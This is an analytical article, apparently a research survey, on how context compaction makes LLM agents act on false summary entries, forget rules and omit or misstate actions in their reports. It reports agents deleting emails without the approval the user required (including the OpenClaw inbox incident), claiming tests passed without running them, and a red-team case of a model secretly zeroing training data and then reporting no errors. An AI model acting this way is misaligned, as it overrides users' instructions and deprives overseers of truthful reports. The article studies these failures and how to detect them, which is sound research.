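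Suppose the database accepts all 5,000 orders in one session and rejects 188 in another, but both sessions have the same summary, which includes the line "March orders loaded into the database". If the fixed instructions and recent turns are also the same, the model reads identical text in both sessions. It is therefore equally likely to give any particular answer in both, including "Yes, the import worked", which is true only in the first. In the locked-file experiment described earlier, reasoning reduced the errors because the right answer was in the context. Here the context doesn't contain the right answer, so the agent needs outside evidence.

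The role assigned to the summary message may also make the agent less likely to question it. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) reports that Claude Code stores the summary as a user message, and that Codex does the same when it compacts locally. A model trained to follow its user might give such a message more weight than its own old notes, though the placement alone doesn't prove this.

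Min and Chen quote a warning that the agent Hermes puts before every summary, telling the model to treat the summary "as background reference, NOT as active instructions". This could stop an agent from obeying an invented instruction, but it doesn't help the agent tell which statements about the past are false.

### Failures that follow a summary entry

Min and Chen traced failed runs back to the summaries to find out how much damage such entries do. They had taken their survival counts from 270 runs in simulated apps, 44 of which failed. They set aside nine of the failures because the task's official solution wrongly compared song lengths in seconds with workout lengths in minutes.

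For each of the remaining 35 runs, a model annotator started from the check that the run had failed, identified the action responsible, and looked for a summary entry that this action carried out. It found one in 29 runs. No tool result supported the entry in 22 of those runs, a tool result contradicted it in 3, and the entry was supported in 4. A second, independent round of annotation agreed in every run on whether the action followed an entry, and nearly always on whether the entry had support.

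The table shows the three main patterns. In the other six runs, the entry repeated one of the agent's earlier choices or presented a partial result as complete.

| Pattern | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The summary changes the meaning of the task | 15 | The user wants to send a friend the movie titles the friend asked for. The summary lists sending "the comma-separated movie list" as a to-do, and the agent sends every title it found. |
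| The summary adds a result nobody asked for | 5 | The user wants a payment refunded. The summary adds a to-do to report the transaction, and the agent submits a transaction number as its answer. |
| The summary contradicts a tool result | 3 | The user wants to know how much they sent to their roommates. The summary has $531.00 for one of them, which doesn't match the transactions, and the agent uses it in the total. |

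Most of these entries made false or unsupported claims about what the user wanted. Only the three contradicted entries, and perhaps some of the six others, misstated what the agent had done. An entry that misstates the task can still make the final report inaccurate. For example, the agent that sent the whole movie list could truthfully report sending it but wrongly add that the user had asked for this.

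The 29 runs are also not independent, because many of the tasks are variants of one another. One group of variants accounts for nine of the failures, all with the same pattern. Counting each pattern once per group leaves 19 cases, 15 of which follow an entry.

When the agent follows a summary entry and then fails, the entry may not have caused the failure. On a separate set of test tasks, the same agent failed 23.2% of the time with these summaries and 15.9% of the time with its full history. If the traced tasks are similar, about two thirds of the failures might have happened even with the full history, perhaps because the agent would have misread the task in the same way without the summary.

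A misstated summary entry can lead an agent to fail a task, but does not always do so. In one task, the user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log, "except I did not meditate today". The log records each habit as yes or no, so the agent should have changed meditation to "no". In all three runs, the summary instead recorded a decision to omit meditation. The agent deleted the line and failed in two runs, but succeeded in the third.

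### Checking each entry against its source

Min and Chen's remedy, which they call source-judged compaction, removes entries that have no identifiable source. It leaves the agent and the summarizing model unchanged and works in four steps:

1. The model writes a summary in the usual way.
2. A program splits the summary into entries and searches the old tool results for passages that share words with each entry.
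3. A second model, Jev, reads the entries, these passages, the latest turn and the previous summary. For each entry it gives a probability p that the entry contains information from a tool result or the previous summary.
4. The program keeps the entry word for word if p ≥ 0.5 and deletes it otherwise.

The agent then works from the shortened summary, which also becomes the "previous summary" at the next compaction. The program has to repeat the check at every compaction because the summarizing model keeps producing new unsupported entries. Without the check, each summary contained about four unsupported decisions or to-dos, whether it came early or late in the session, even though only a fifth of such entries carried over into the next summary.

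For the habit log, Jev gave the decision to omit meditation a probability of 0.15, so the program deleted that decision. The agent then had to rely on the user's original request, which always stays in the context, and it succeeded in all three runs.

Jev judged 3% of the exact identifiers in the summaries unsupported, compared with 21% of decisions, 68% of open to-dos and 86% of pending user requests. The last figure is high partly because the user's instruction doesn't count as a source. Jev is also too strict. In a sample of 300 decisions and to-dos, it passed only 64% of the entries that annotators considered supported, although 97% of those it passed were supported. These rates imply that fewer than one in five decisions and to-dos lacked a source, while Jev flagged 39%.

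The table shows the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three runs.

| Tasks and model | Full history | Summary | Summary with source check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated apps, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6% | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| Simulated apps, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8% | 55.4% | 62.5% |
| Office work, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8% | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| Office work, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6% | 74.7% | 76.8% |

The check helped most on the simulated apps, where it recovered between a third and two thirds of the loss caused by compaction. The gain in the last row is two tasks out of 95, and the average success rate there fell by one percentage point. The check costs less than $0.002 per task. It seems to need a separate judge, because when the summarizing model checked its own entries, the agent did worse than with no check in three of the four settings.

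Checking whether entries have a source does little to separate correct entries from incorrect ones. In the same sample, 92.2% of the supported entries and 90.6% of the unsupported ones were correct, meaning that an agent could follow them without failing the task. The check probably helps because it deletes the summarizing model's plans and interpretations, which makes the agent go back to the user's own words.

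This limits its value for the record of actions. In Tamba's case, the script had printed its results to the terminal, and terminal output is a tool result, so the false entry about A1 and A2 would have had a source and the check would probably have kept it. The check might also delete a true entry. A command that removes a file usually prints nothing, so there may be no output to support the entry "deleted the saved sessions file", even though the command is in the history.

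A false entry that gets past the check once also has a source from then on, since the previous summary counts as one.

### Testing a summary against the next steps

Slipstream, a system by Chen, Pan and colleagues, tests a summary against what the agent does next. In ordinary compaction, the agent waits for the summary and then continues from it. If the summary is wrong, the next steps will be consistent with the error, so they can't reveal it. In Slipstream, the agent keeps working from the old context while a model writes the summary. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has taken an average of 2.1 more steps in search tasks and 3.7 in coding, all without being influenced by the summary.

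A judge model then compares the summary with these steps in two ways. The plan check gives a score from 0 to 10 for whether the steps pursue what the summary lists as open. The statement check does the same for whether the summary contains the facts that the steps rely on. The overall score is

score = (plan + statements) / 2, rounded to a whole number

and Slipstream accepts the summary if the score is at least 7. If the score is lower, the judge describes the problem and the system repairs that part of the summary. The agent then continues from the summary with the new steps added word for word.

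One failure in ordinary compaction shows what the test is meant to catch. A search agent was looking for a first name shared by two people whose mothers also shared a first name. It had partly verified Tom, the right answer, and hadn't yet checked Declan or Brian. The summary listed only Declan and Brian, so the agent moved on to Declan and never came back to Tom. With the old context, it would next have continued verifying Tom. A judge comparing that step with the summary could have noticed that Tom was missing.

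Chen, Pan and colleagues tested Slipstream with two open models on search and coding tasks, at three compaction thresholds each. Accuracy rose in all twelve combinations, by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points, and tasks took 11.3% to 39.7% less time because the agent no longer had to wait for summaries. At the top of that accuracy range, Qwen3.5-9B solved 30.8% of the coding issues instead of 22.0%. When the researchers removed the judge but still let the agent work during compaction, most of the time saving remained but accuracy hardly improved, so the higher accuracy came from the judge.

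These tests used low thresholds for compaction, at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens for coding and 16,000 to 64,000 for search. Compaction therefore happened far more often than in most current products, so the gains could be smaller at normal settings.

Slipstream tests whether a summary is good enough to continue from. Its judge reads only the summary and the new steps, so it doesn't check the summary against the old history. Suppose the harness compacts the sales agent's session while the agent is formatting a chart. The summary contains the false line "March orders loaded into the database", and the next three steps change the chart's colors and labels. None of those steps depends on the import, so the false line can pass. It can also pass if the agent's reasoning already treats the import as successful, because the summary then matches that reasoning.

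The scoring also lets summaries pass with known gaps. A summary that scores 10 for the plan and 4 for the statements gets a 7 overall and passes, although the judge's instructions describe a 4 as missing key information that "could cause confusion".

Chen, Pan and colleagues defend the short test window by showing that 88% of errors in coding and all errors in search first appeared within three steps. But, like RECAP, they counted only changes in the agent's behavior as errors, so their test can miss a false entry that matters only for the final report. A judge would have to compare each claim about a past action with the logged call, its result and its exit code to catch such an entry at compaction. Neither Slipstream nor the source check does this.

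## Why forgotten actions go unreported

Suppose an agent fixing a login bug deletes a file of saved sessions, sees that the tests still fail, and restores the file from a backup. The harness later compacts the history, and the summary doesn't mention the file. In its final report, the agent describes only the bug fix and the new tests. Even an agent trying to report everything would write the same report, because nothing in its context shows that it deleted a file.

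### The argument and its premises

Let H stand for the whole history of a session again. Let C(H) be everything in the agent's context after compaction, meaning the fixed instructions, the summary and any recent turns kept word for word. The argument has three premises:

1. The agent's report depends only on its context and on anything it looks up.
2. Compaction can turn two different histories into the same context, so that C(H_A) = C(H_B) although H_A ≠ H_B.
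3. The agent looks nothing up before it reports.

If all three hold, then for every possible report

P(report | H_A) = P(report | H_B)

The agent is exactly as likely to write "I deleted nothing" after a history with a deletion as after one without.

An agent's report of its actions depends only on the context because the model keeps nothing between calls. In Tirmazi and colleagues' formal model of compaction, one function turns the history into a compacted text, and a second answers a question using only that text. Random sampling doesn't help recover what the text omits, because the random choices don't depend on which history took place.

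*KVMEM* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on storing an agent's old context, uses the case of two histories with the same summary, C(H_A) = C(H_B), to show that no lossy summary can guarantee an answer to every later question. Such histories must exist because there are far more possible long texts than short ones. But a summary doesn't have to lose any particular fact, and one short line would be enough to record the deleted file. Whether the summary includes that line depends on what the summarizing model keeps, and the model is usually prompted to keep whatever helps the agent continue.

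Cost and habit often keep agents from looking up their earlier actions. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that summarizing an 800,000-token history afresh in 100,000 tokens with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes, so harnesses don't do this for every question. Searching the action log once before the final report would be much less expensive, but the agent needs a reason to search.

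The argument also requires the two contexts to be the same. If the turns kept word for word include the command that restored the file, the agent can work out that the file had been missing. It might still not mention this, but lost information would not be the cause.

### A question the context can't answer

Let H_A be the session in which the agent deleted and restored the file, and H_B a session in which it never touched the file. Both sessions end with the summary "Login bug fixed. Regression test added. All tests pass." Suppose the two sessions are equally likely, and the user asks, "Did you delete anything?"

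Let y be the probability that the agent answers "yes", which must be the same in both sessions. If the agent otherwise answers "no", its chance of being wrong is

½ × (1 − y) + ½ × y = ½

whatever y is. Better reasoning can't improve on this. The agent avoids the error only if it says that it can't tell or if it checks the log. Looking at the disk wouldn't be enough, because the file is back in its place.

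Deletions of this kind presumably happen in far fewer than half of sessions. If they happen in 2% of the sessions with this summary, an agent that always answers "no" is right 98% of the time. It could be right to be 98% confident in that answer, but it would miss every deletion.

An agent that answered "I can't tell" to every question after a compaction would never be wrong, but users would learn nothing from its answers.

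Tirmazi and colleagues tested something close to this example with Anthropic's compaction service and Claude Opus 4.8. They put a list of 15,000 web addresses into the context as if the model had written it. In the compaction prompt, they warned the model that it would later have to say whether a given address had been on the list. After compaction, they asked about 200 addresses, half of them from the list, and allowed only "yes" or "no" answers. They ran the test three times with different lists.

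| | Listed addresses the model denied | Unlisted addresses it claimed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| After compaction, first run | 97% | 4% | 50.5% |
| After compaction, second run | 79% | 28% | 53.5% |
| After compaction, third run | 63% | 48% | 55.5% |
| With the full list in the context | 4% | 0% | 2% |

After compaction, the model did no better than guessing. In the first run it denied nearly everything, as an agent would if it treated a missing record as evidence that nothing had happened.

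The test was hard because the summaries had less than one bit of space per address. At that size, even the best possible method would be wrong about a quarter of the time for arbitrary strings. Agents usually take tens or hundreds of actions in a session, not 15,000, so a summary could cover a much larger share of them. The experiment shows what happens after an agent loses the record, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

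### Whether an agent notices a gap

An agent has to suspect that something is missing before it will check the log or say "I can't tell." The limited evidence suggests that agents often don't suspect this.

*The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself* (Waites, 2026) describes a test of a compaction program set to run after a single message. The program's log confirmed that it had run, reading 3,404 tokens and writing 541. When Waites asked the agent whether it had experienced compaction, it correctly explained what compaction is but said that it hadn't happened yet. Asked whether its context contained a summary, the agent said yes and described the contents. Waites then asked how the summary had got there. The agent said that the system had provided it at the start of the conversation as a "briefing or recap", and denied that it was evidence of compaction.

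The agent faced the same problem here as with the deleted file. A harness could begin a new session with a briefing, and the model might then read much the same text as it would after compaction. The agent's explanation was therefore possible, but the agent was too sure of it. Waites adds that the agent would need to remember the time before it had a summary to recognize the change, and compaction removes that memory.

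Waites then had the harness add a line with the number of compactions so far. With the same model and prompts, the agent answered that it had been through one compaction. This is an anecdote about one agent, and Waites asked about compaction in general rather than about a missing action.

Some harnesses already tell the agent when they compact its history. The harness in *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, uses a fixed notice that earlier turns were summarized. This notice can be wrong about the oldest turns, which the harness may delete without summarizing. It reserves a fifth of the context window for writing the summary, and if the history doesn't fit in the rest, it drops the oldest turns before the summarizing model reads the history. If compaction started with the window 90% full, for example, the model would never see roughly the oldest ninth of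 the history.

A harness might instead try to detect a gap from the agent's own uncertainty. *Cooperative Memory Paging with Keyword Bookmarks for Long-Horizon LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a pilot test of this with GPT-4o-mini, using conversations reduced to their gist. The test measured uncertainty by how improbable the model rated the words of its own answer. When the model lacked information it needed, it often gave a simpler, more generic and more confident answer instead of becoming less certain. For example, a model that has lost the fact that a user has a peanut allergy recommends restaurants without the caution it would otherwise show. The paper concludes from the pilot that the system should tell the model what it compressed.

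The same could easily happen with a final report. "Fixed the login bug, all tests pass" is easier to write than a report that also has to explain why the agent deleted and restored a file, so the agent runs into no difficulty that might alert it to the omission. But GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and newer ones may be better at noticing that something is missing.

An agent may also fail to notice that it has lost the record of its actions because it can keep making progress without it. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan et al., 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol lost little or no accuracy on a broad range of long tasks when the harness compacted their context often. Performance on long software tasks didn't collapse even when each context contained at most one action, which left the agent with almost no direct record of what it had done.

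*Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), subtitled "A Lossy Memory Is Worse Than an Empty One", distinguishes memories that still contain the source of a claim, which let the model correct an error, from memories that have dropped it, which don't. The subtitle seems plausible for self-reports. An agent with an empty context would have to report that it has no record of what it did, whereas an agent with a tidy summary has enough to write a convincing report.

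An agent can know about a gap in its record if the summarizing model notes the gap in the summary. In the test with web addresses, the model wrote in all three summaries that the whole list didn't fit and that later answers would contain errors. However, the compaction prompt had described the upcoming questions, which standard prompts don't do, and the answer format gave the model no way to mark an answer as uncertain.

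A warning also doesn't restore the record of the action. An agent with a compaction counter in its context can at best say something like "I have no record of deleting anything, but my history was compacted once." This is accurate and gives both the agent and the user a reason to check the log. None of these tests measured whether an agent with such a warning checks the log.

### Remembering the action but losing the rule

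An agent can also fail to report an action that is still in its context, because it has lost the instruction to report it. Suppose the user began the session with "Tell me about anything you delete, even if you put it back." The harness later compacts the history into a summary that omits this instruction. The agent then deletes and restores a file, and both commands are still in its context when it writes the report. Without the instruction, the agent treats the reversed deletion as a minor detail and leaves it out.

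*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how compaction affects whether agents follow rules. Each test session begins with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent does a long series of harmless tasks and is then asked to do something that would break the rule. Chen tested nine rules on seven models. With the rule in the context, no model broke it. After one compaction, the models broke it 30% of the time. When they had never received the rule, they did what it forbade 47% of the time, since most of the requests were ordinary.

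The violations happened because compaction removed the rules. Three judge models checked 81 of the compacted contexts, and by majority vote only 18 still contained the rule. The agent never broke the rule in those 18 cases, but it did in 40% of the other 63. Chen also edited summaries for one model, GLM-5.1, which broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary left the rule out and never when Chen put it back.

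Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 for general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's personal data. Models often follow these norms without a reminder. An instruction to report every deletion is probably closer to a company rule, because models don't do this by default.

Chen used very short summaries, which exaggerates the loss. When the summary limit rose from 15 words to 300, the share of summaries that kept the rule rose from 23% to 88%, and violations fell from 28% to 7%. Real summaries are often longer than 300 words, though they also have more history to cover. The loss also grew over repeated compactions, and violations reached 78% after four.

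*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested an agent based on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on a full email inbox. The user asked it to suggest emails to delete and added "don't act until I tell you to." In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, the user sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The paper's figures imply that the agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%).

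They also placed 15 instructions at the start of conversations of about 100,000 tokens. On average, the compaction methods kept only 17% of them. Two simple methods, one of which keeps only the last five turns, kept essentially none, while GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% in its best case and 6.7% in its worst. Instructions about how the agent should do its work, which might include an instruction to report deletions, did worst with every method. In coding sessions with instructions taken from real GitHub issues, no method kept more than 28.6%.

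Those figures may be too pessimistic for everyday use. In the comparison of 44 real coding sessions described earlier, summaries kept about four in five of the users' constraints, though these included features to build, which the agent needs to know about for the rest of the task.

A simple formula shows how lost rules and lost actions combine. Let a be the probability that the action is still on record when the agent reports, r the probability that the instruction to report it is, and b the probability that the agent would mention the action without being told to. If the agent always follows an instruction it still has, and the two losses are independent, then

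P(the report includes the action) = a × (r + (1 − r) × b)

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent reports an action 90% of the time when the instruction to report it survives and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If the instruction survives 80% of the time, the agent reports the action 74% of the time. With the 17% survival rate from Wang and colleagues, that falls to 23%. Losing the instruction could therefore cause more omissions than losing the record of the action, even though the agent remembers most of what it did.

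Neither experiment measured what agents reported. The closest evidence comes from one of Chen's nine rules, which set the channel for sending status reports. Violations of that rule rose by 43 percentage points, but it did not cover what the reports should contain.

An agent's report may also include an action but omit the reason the user would object to it. In one of the inbox sessions, the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten. If the user had asked for a report, the agent would probably have listed the deletions as finished work. It couldn't have added that the user had told it to wait, because it no longer had that instruction.

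### Self-reports in 5,851 coding sessions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' reports with their action logs in a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions by real developers, with 355,942 tool calls. About 83% of the sessions were with Claude Code. The researchers took the agent's last message in each session as its self-report and had Claude Haiku 4.5 split it into separate claims, such as "fixed the login handler" or "all tests pass". They then matched each claim to at most one action in the log.

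Their measure of *omission* is the share of actions that no claim matches:

omission = 1 − (matched actions / all actions)

Across 5,115 sessions, the average report left out 90.6% of the agent's actions, and the median report left out 94.9%.

A second measure, *recoverability*, is how well a reader could reconstruct the agent's actions from its report. Haiku 4.5 read only the report and listed the kinds of action the report implied, using six categories such as reading, writing and running commands. The researchers compared the number in each category with the log and computed an F1 score, which combines the share of listed actions that are right (precision) with the share of logged actions that the list covers (recall). The mean score was 0.202, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

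Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe this as recovering about a fifth of the log, which is a generous reading of an F1 score of 0.202. If everything on the list were correct, that score would mean the list covered only about 11% of the log, close to the 9.4% from the other measure.

Reports were only slightly less complete when the work had gone badly. The omission rate was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

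### How much of the omission is just brevity

The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. Because each claim can match only one action, a report with four claims about 59 actions has an omission score of at least

1 − 4/59 ≈ 0.93

even if every claim is accurate and the agent remembers everything. The observed median of 0.949 is barely higher. Recoverability has a similar limit. A correct list of four actions would score 2 × 4 / (4 + 59) ≈ 0.13, and the observed median was 0.143.

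The matching rule also counts some actions as missing even though the message reports them. For example, "Updated all eight handlers" covers eight edits but matches only one. The study also scored only the last message, although the sessions contained about seven agent messages on average. Some of the earlier messages were brief progress notes, but others may have reported work that didn't need repeating in the last one.

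An omission score also gives every action the same weight. About 0.3% of the actions were commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder and its contents or overwriting the shared copy of a project. The study didn't score these separately. Leaving out 90% of these commands would be serious, unlike leaving out 90% of file reads, but it would barely change the overall average.

The study's attempt to measure false claims failed. Haiku 4.5 judged whether the log supported claims that simple text matching couldn't place. To check the model's verdicts, the researchers judged 99 of these claims by hand without seeing how the model had judged them.

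| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| By hand: supported | 29 | 7 |
| By hand: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The model and the hand check agreed on 55 of 99 claims. About 45% agreement would be expected by chance, so kappa is 0.185, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The model was too lenient, accepting 67% of the claims when the hand check accepted 36%. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from the model's figure of 35.3% unsupported claims. The same leniency probably makes the omission score a little too low, because the model counted some actions as reported when the reports didn't really describe them.

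The hand-checked claims still include clear misstatements. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching through the test files without running any of them. Another said it had pushed its changes to the shared project, but the log contained no push. The researchers suggest that the agents may have believed both claims, but don't say whether either session had been compacted.

### Reports that drift toward the plan

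Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports resemble what the agent planned more than what it did. They turned the plan P, the log L and the report R into sequences of the same six action types. LCS(X, Y) is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both X and Y in the same order, though not necessarily without gaps. Then

divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

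where |P| and |R| are the numbers of steps in the plan and the report. Divergence is the share of the plan that the agent didn't carry out in order. Repair is positive if the report fits the plan better than it fits the log.

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads two files and makes the edit but never runs the tests. It reports that it made the edit and ran the tests. The log contains two of the three planned steps, so divergence is 1 − 2/3 ≈ 0.33. Both reported steps are in the plan but only one is in the log, so repair is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

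Across 2,327 sessions, reports resembled the plan more when the agent had departed from it. The repair score rose by 0.77 as divergence went from 0 to 1, and the correlation between them was 0.55. The median repair score was zero, so reports didn't generally favor the plan.

Part of this relationship follows from the definitions. If the agent carries out its whole plan in order, every planned step is also in the log, so any part of the report that fits the plan fits the log too. Repair then can't be positive. More generally,

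repair ≤ divergence × |P| / |R|

so the highest possible score rises with divergence, whatever the agent writes. With a typical plan of six steps and a report of four claims, this limit no longer matters once divergence exceeds about two thirds. The researchers controlled for the lengths of the three sequences but not for this limit, so the real tendency may be weaker than 0.77 suggests.

Still, one would expect an agent that has lost some of its record to drift toward the plan. Compaction prompts usually ask for the plan or the next steps, so the plan may survive when the record of what happened to it doesn't. But an agent with its full history could drift too, because models tend to follow their own earlier reasoning over the facts in the context. The study can't separate these causes.

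### Testing the effect of compaction on reports

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich didn't record which sessions had been compacted, so their omission score doesn't directly measure forgetting. They found that the number of turns in a session didn't predict omission once they controlled for the numbers of actions and claims. This seems to be evidence against forgetting as a common cause of omissions, because one might expect forgetting to make reports on longer sessions less complete.

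But this is weak evidence, because the number of turns is a poor guide to whether the harness compacted the history. Compaction is also too rare to affect the average much. In the other collection of coding sessions described earlier, only 8.8% had a compaction. If the same were true here, and reports in the compacted sessions mentioned no actions instead of 9.4% of them, the average share of actions omitted would rise by less than one percentage point.

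A researcher could test this better by marking the point of compaction in a session's log and comparing omission rates for the actions before and after it. Using the same session removes differences between users, tasks and agents.

An agent may mention older actions less often even with its full history, so the researcher would also need a control report. The same model could write two reports on the same session, one from its compacted context and one from the full history. The harness often stores that history, and many sessions are compacted well before they reach the limit of the largest context windows, so the model could often read all of it. The table gives an invented example with 60 actions before the compaction and 20 after it.

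| Report written from | Earlier actions mentioned | Later actions mentioned | Omission, earlier and later | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The compacted context | 2 of 60 | 3 of 20 | 97% and 85% | 12 points |
| The full history | 4 of 60 | 2 of 20 | 93% and 90% | 3 points |

Here compaction would account for about 8 of the 12 points, before rounding. One report mentions five actions and the other six, so their difference in length explains little of the gap.

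Each report mentions so few actions that the researcher would need many sessions. Choosing in advance the actions a user would want to hear about, such as deletions, sent messages and failed commands, would help, as would counting a claim like "updated all eight handlers" as covering all eight edits. A third report, written from the compacted context with the user's original instructions put back, would show how many omissions came from losing a rule in those instructions rather than the record of an action.

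## Telling forgetting from concealment

Suppose the user in the login-bug example reads the action log and finds that the agent deleted and restored a file without reporting it. Compaction may have removed the record of the deletion from the agent's context, or the agent may have known about the deletion and chosen not to report it. Both would produce the same incomplete report, so the user needs other evidence to tell them apart.

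### What concealment requires

An agent conceals an action when all three of these are true:

1. It had the information when it wrote its report, either in its context or from something it had looked up.
2. It left the action out.
3. It left the action out so that the reader wouldn't learn of it.

An omission requires only the second. If the agent has forgotten the action, the first is false, so its report can't be concealing anything.

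In *Lying and Deception* (2010), the philosopher Thomas Carson similarly distinguishes withholding information, which is merely not offering it, from concealing it, which requires doing something to hide it. He adds that withholding can amount to deception when there is a clear expectation or promise that the information will be given. So an agent that doesn't report a deletion may do nothing wrong in one session, but may deceive its user in another where the user asked to hear about every deletion. The definition of concealment above is slightly wider than Carson's because it also covers deliberate silence.

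The third condition is hard to apply to language models because people disagree about whether models intend anything. An investigator can instead check whether, with everything else the same, the agent leaves the action out when the reader would object to it and mentions it when the reader wouldn't.

Research on language models also separates honesty from accuracy. MASK, a 2025 benchmark by Ren and colleagues, first asks a model neutral questions to find out what it believes, then pressures it to say something else. A statement is accurate if it matches the facts and honest if it matches the model's belief. When judging an agent's report, the agent's context can stand in for its belief, so "I deleted nothing" is inaccurate but honest if the context contains no trace of the deletion.

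An agent can also try to hide something and still give an accurate report. Suppose the agent's summary contains a false entry that it emailed a customer list to the wrong address, and the agent, believing it, leaves the email out of its report to avoid blame. The report is accurate because no email was sent.

### Brevity, carelessness and unread logs

Agents leave most actions out of a report to keep it short, so many omissions are neither forgetting nor concealment. A user's preferences can make this worse. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested assistants that remember things about their users. They left out facts that mattered to the user's decision, without saying so, at rates between 0.07 and 0.49 depending on the model. Much of the missing content came back when the assistants first decided which points they had to mention and then applied the user's profile, so they evidently had the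 information and weren't determined to hide it.

An agent can also be careless with evidence it has or could easily get. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) describes a run in which GPT-5 tried to enter a project's folder. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It built a website in the wrong folder and saw no error until step 23. If the user had asked at step 22 where the site was, the agent would probably have said in good faith that it was in the project's folder.

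Finally, an agent may know that its record has gaps and not check the log. *The locked chat* (EshAlora, 2026) is a user's account of a very long role-playing chat with Claude. After several compactions, the model received a system notice that the full transcript was in a file it could read. After a later compaction, Claude Opus 5.5 guessed at a missing event and got it wrong. It tried to look up the old text only after the user asked what it could still see, and both attempts failed. An agent that guesses in this way is negligent. If it avoided the log because it expected to find something it would have to report, that would be close to concealment.

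The table shows what should bring a missing action into the report in each case.

| Case | Did the agent have the information? | What should bring the action back |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | No | Restoring the record |
| Brevity | Yes | Asking for a longer report |
| Carelessness | Yes, or it could have checked easily | Asking about that kind of action |
| Unread log | Only by looking it up | Telling the agent to read the log |
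| Concealment | Yes | Removing the reason to hide it, if anything |

### Searching the context

A harness can save the exact text that the model received when it wrote the report. Investigators can search that text for the deletion command, the file's name and vaguer descriptions such as "cleanup of test data". If the text contains no trace of the deletion and the log shows that the agent didn't look anything up, the agent couldn't have concealed the deletion in the report. Investigators can't do this search when the summary is encrypted, as it is with some of OpenAI's models.

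Finding the command in the context proves less, because models often overlook information in their context, as in AMA-Bench. The agent's reasoning just before the report may help. A line such as "better not mention the deletion" would be strong evidence of concealment, but its absence is only weak evidence of innocence, because models don't always write down what influences them.

### Asking the agent

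An investigator can also ask the agent what it did. "List every file you deleted" is a better question than "Did you delete the sessions file?", because an agent might say yes to the second without having any record of the deletion. Asking in a copy of the session is best, because the question becomes part of the context and can affect later answers.

If the agent names the deletion without looking anything up, a record of the deletion was in its context. The agent had not forgotten it, but may have left it out only for brevity. If the agent denies the deletion, it may have forgotten it, overlooked it or decided to hide it.

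The wording of the agent's original report matters too. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, mention another team's red-team test in which a model secretly replaced vectors from a training run with zeros. It reported "no operational errors" and disclosed the change only when asked directly. An agent might leave out the change to keep its report brief, but brevity doesn't explain a false assurance that nothing had gone wrong.

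Asking an agent how it usually behaves is much less useful. *AgentHabit* (2026) gave 14 models a questionnaire ten times each and told them to describe their typical rather than ideal behavior. In 96.4% of the answers, the models said they explicitly admit their mistakes. In actual tasks, they did so 22.9% of the time.

### The February 2026 inbox incident

Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, had an OpenClaw agent sort her email. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to." The agent began deleting hundreds of emails. Willison describes a screenshot in which Yue tells it three times to stop between 6:01 and 6:03 PM, while the agent keeps running commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping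 until we clear everything old". She stopped it by running to her computer and killing the processes.

Yue blamed compaction. The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which she said lost her instruction. Her explanation is plausible, since the agent in Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment also deleted emails without approval only after compaction.

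But the agent later seemed to contradict Yue. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reports that she told the agent she had asked it not to act until she approved, then asked, "do you remember that?" The agent replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it."

This reply is poor evidence that the agent remembered the instruction while it was deleting emails. Yue repeated the instruction in her question and said that the agent had broken it, so the model could have written the same reply without any earlier record. The agent also said that it had archived emails, which Yue hadn't mentioned, so it probably had a record of its actions. It could have had that record without still having the instruction.

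A neutral question, such as "What did I ask you to do with this inbox?", would have been more informative if asked right away. The agent soon wrote the rule into its permanent memory file, and from then on it could answer correctly by reading the file.

Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* suggests that part of the instruction may also have survived the compaction. For example, the summary might have contained "user wants to review suggestions" but not the ban on acting first. Searching the summary would settle this. Without that check, compaction remains Yue's explanation rather than an established cause, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records it that way. Yue had removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find from the agent's files beforehand, but was unsure whether she had missed any.

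Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after her new messages. Perhaps the harness didn't pass them to the model until a running command had finished. According to Tom's Hardware, readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop", but her messages were longer.

The agent described the deletions when Yue asked about them, so none of this looks like concealment. It remains unclear whether the agent broke a rule that was still in its context.

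### Confessions and unknowing misreports

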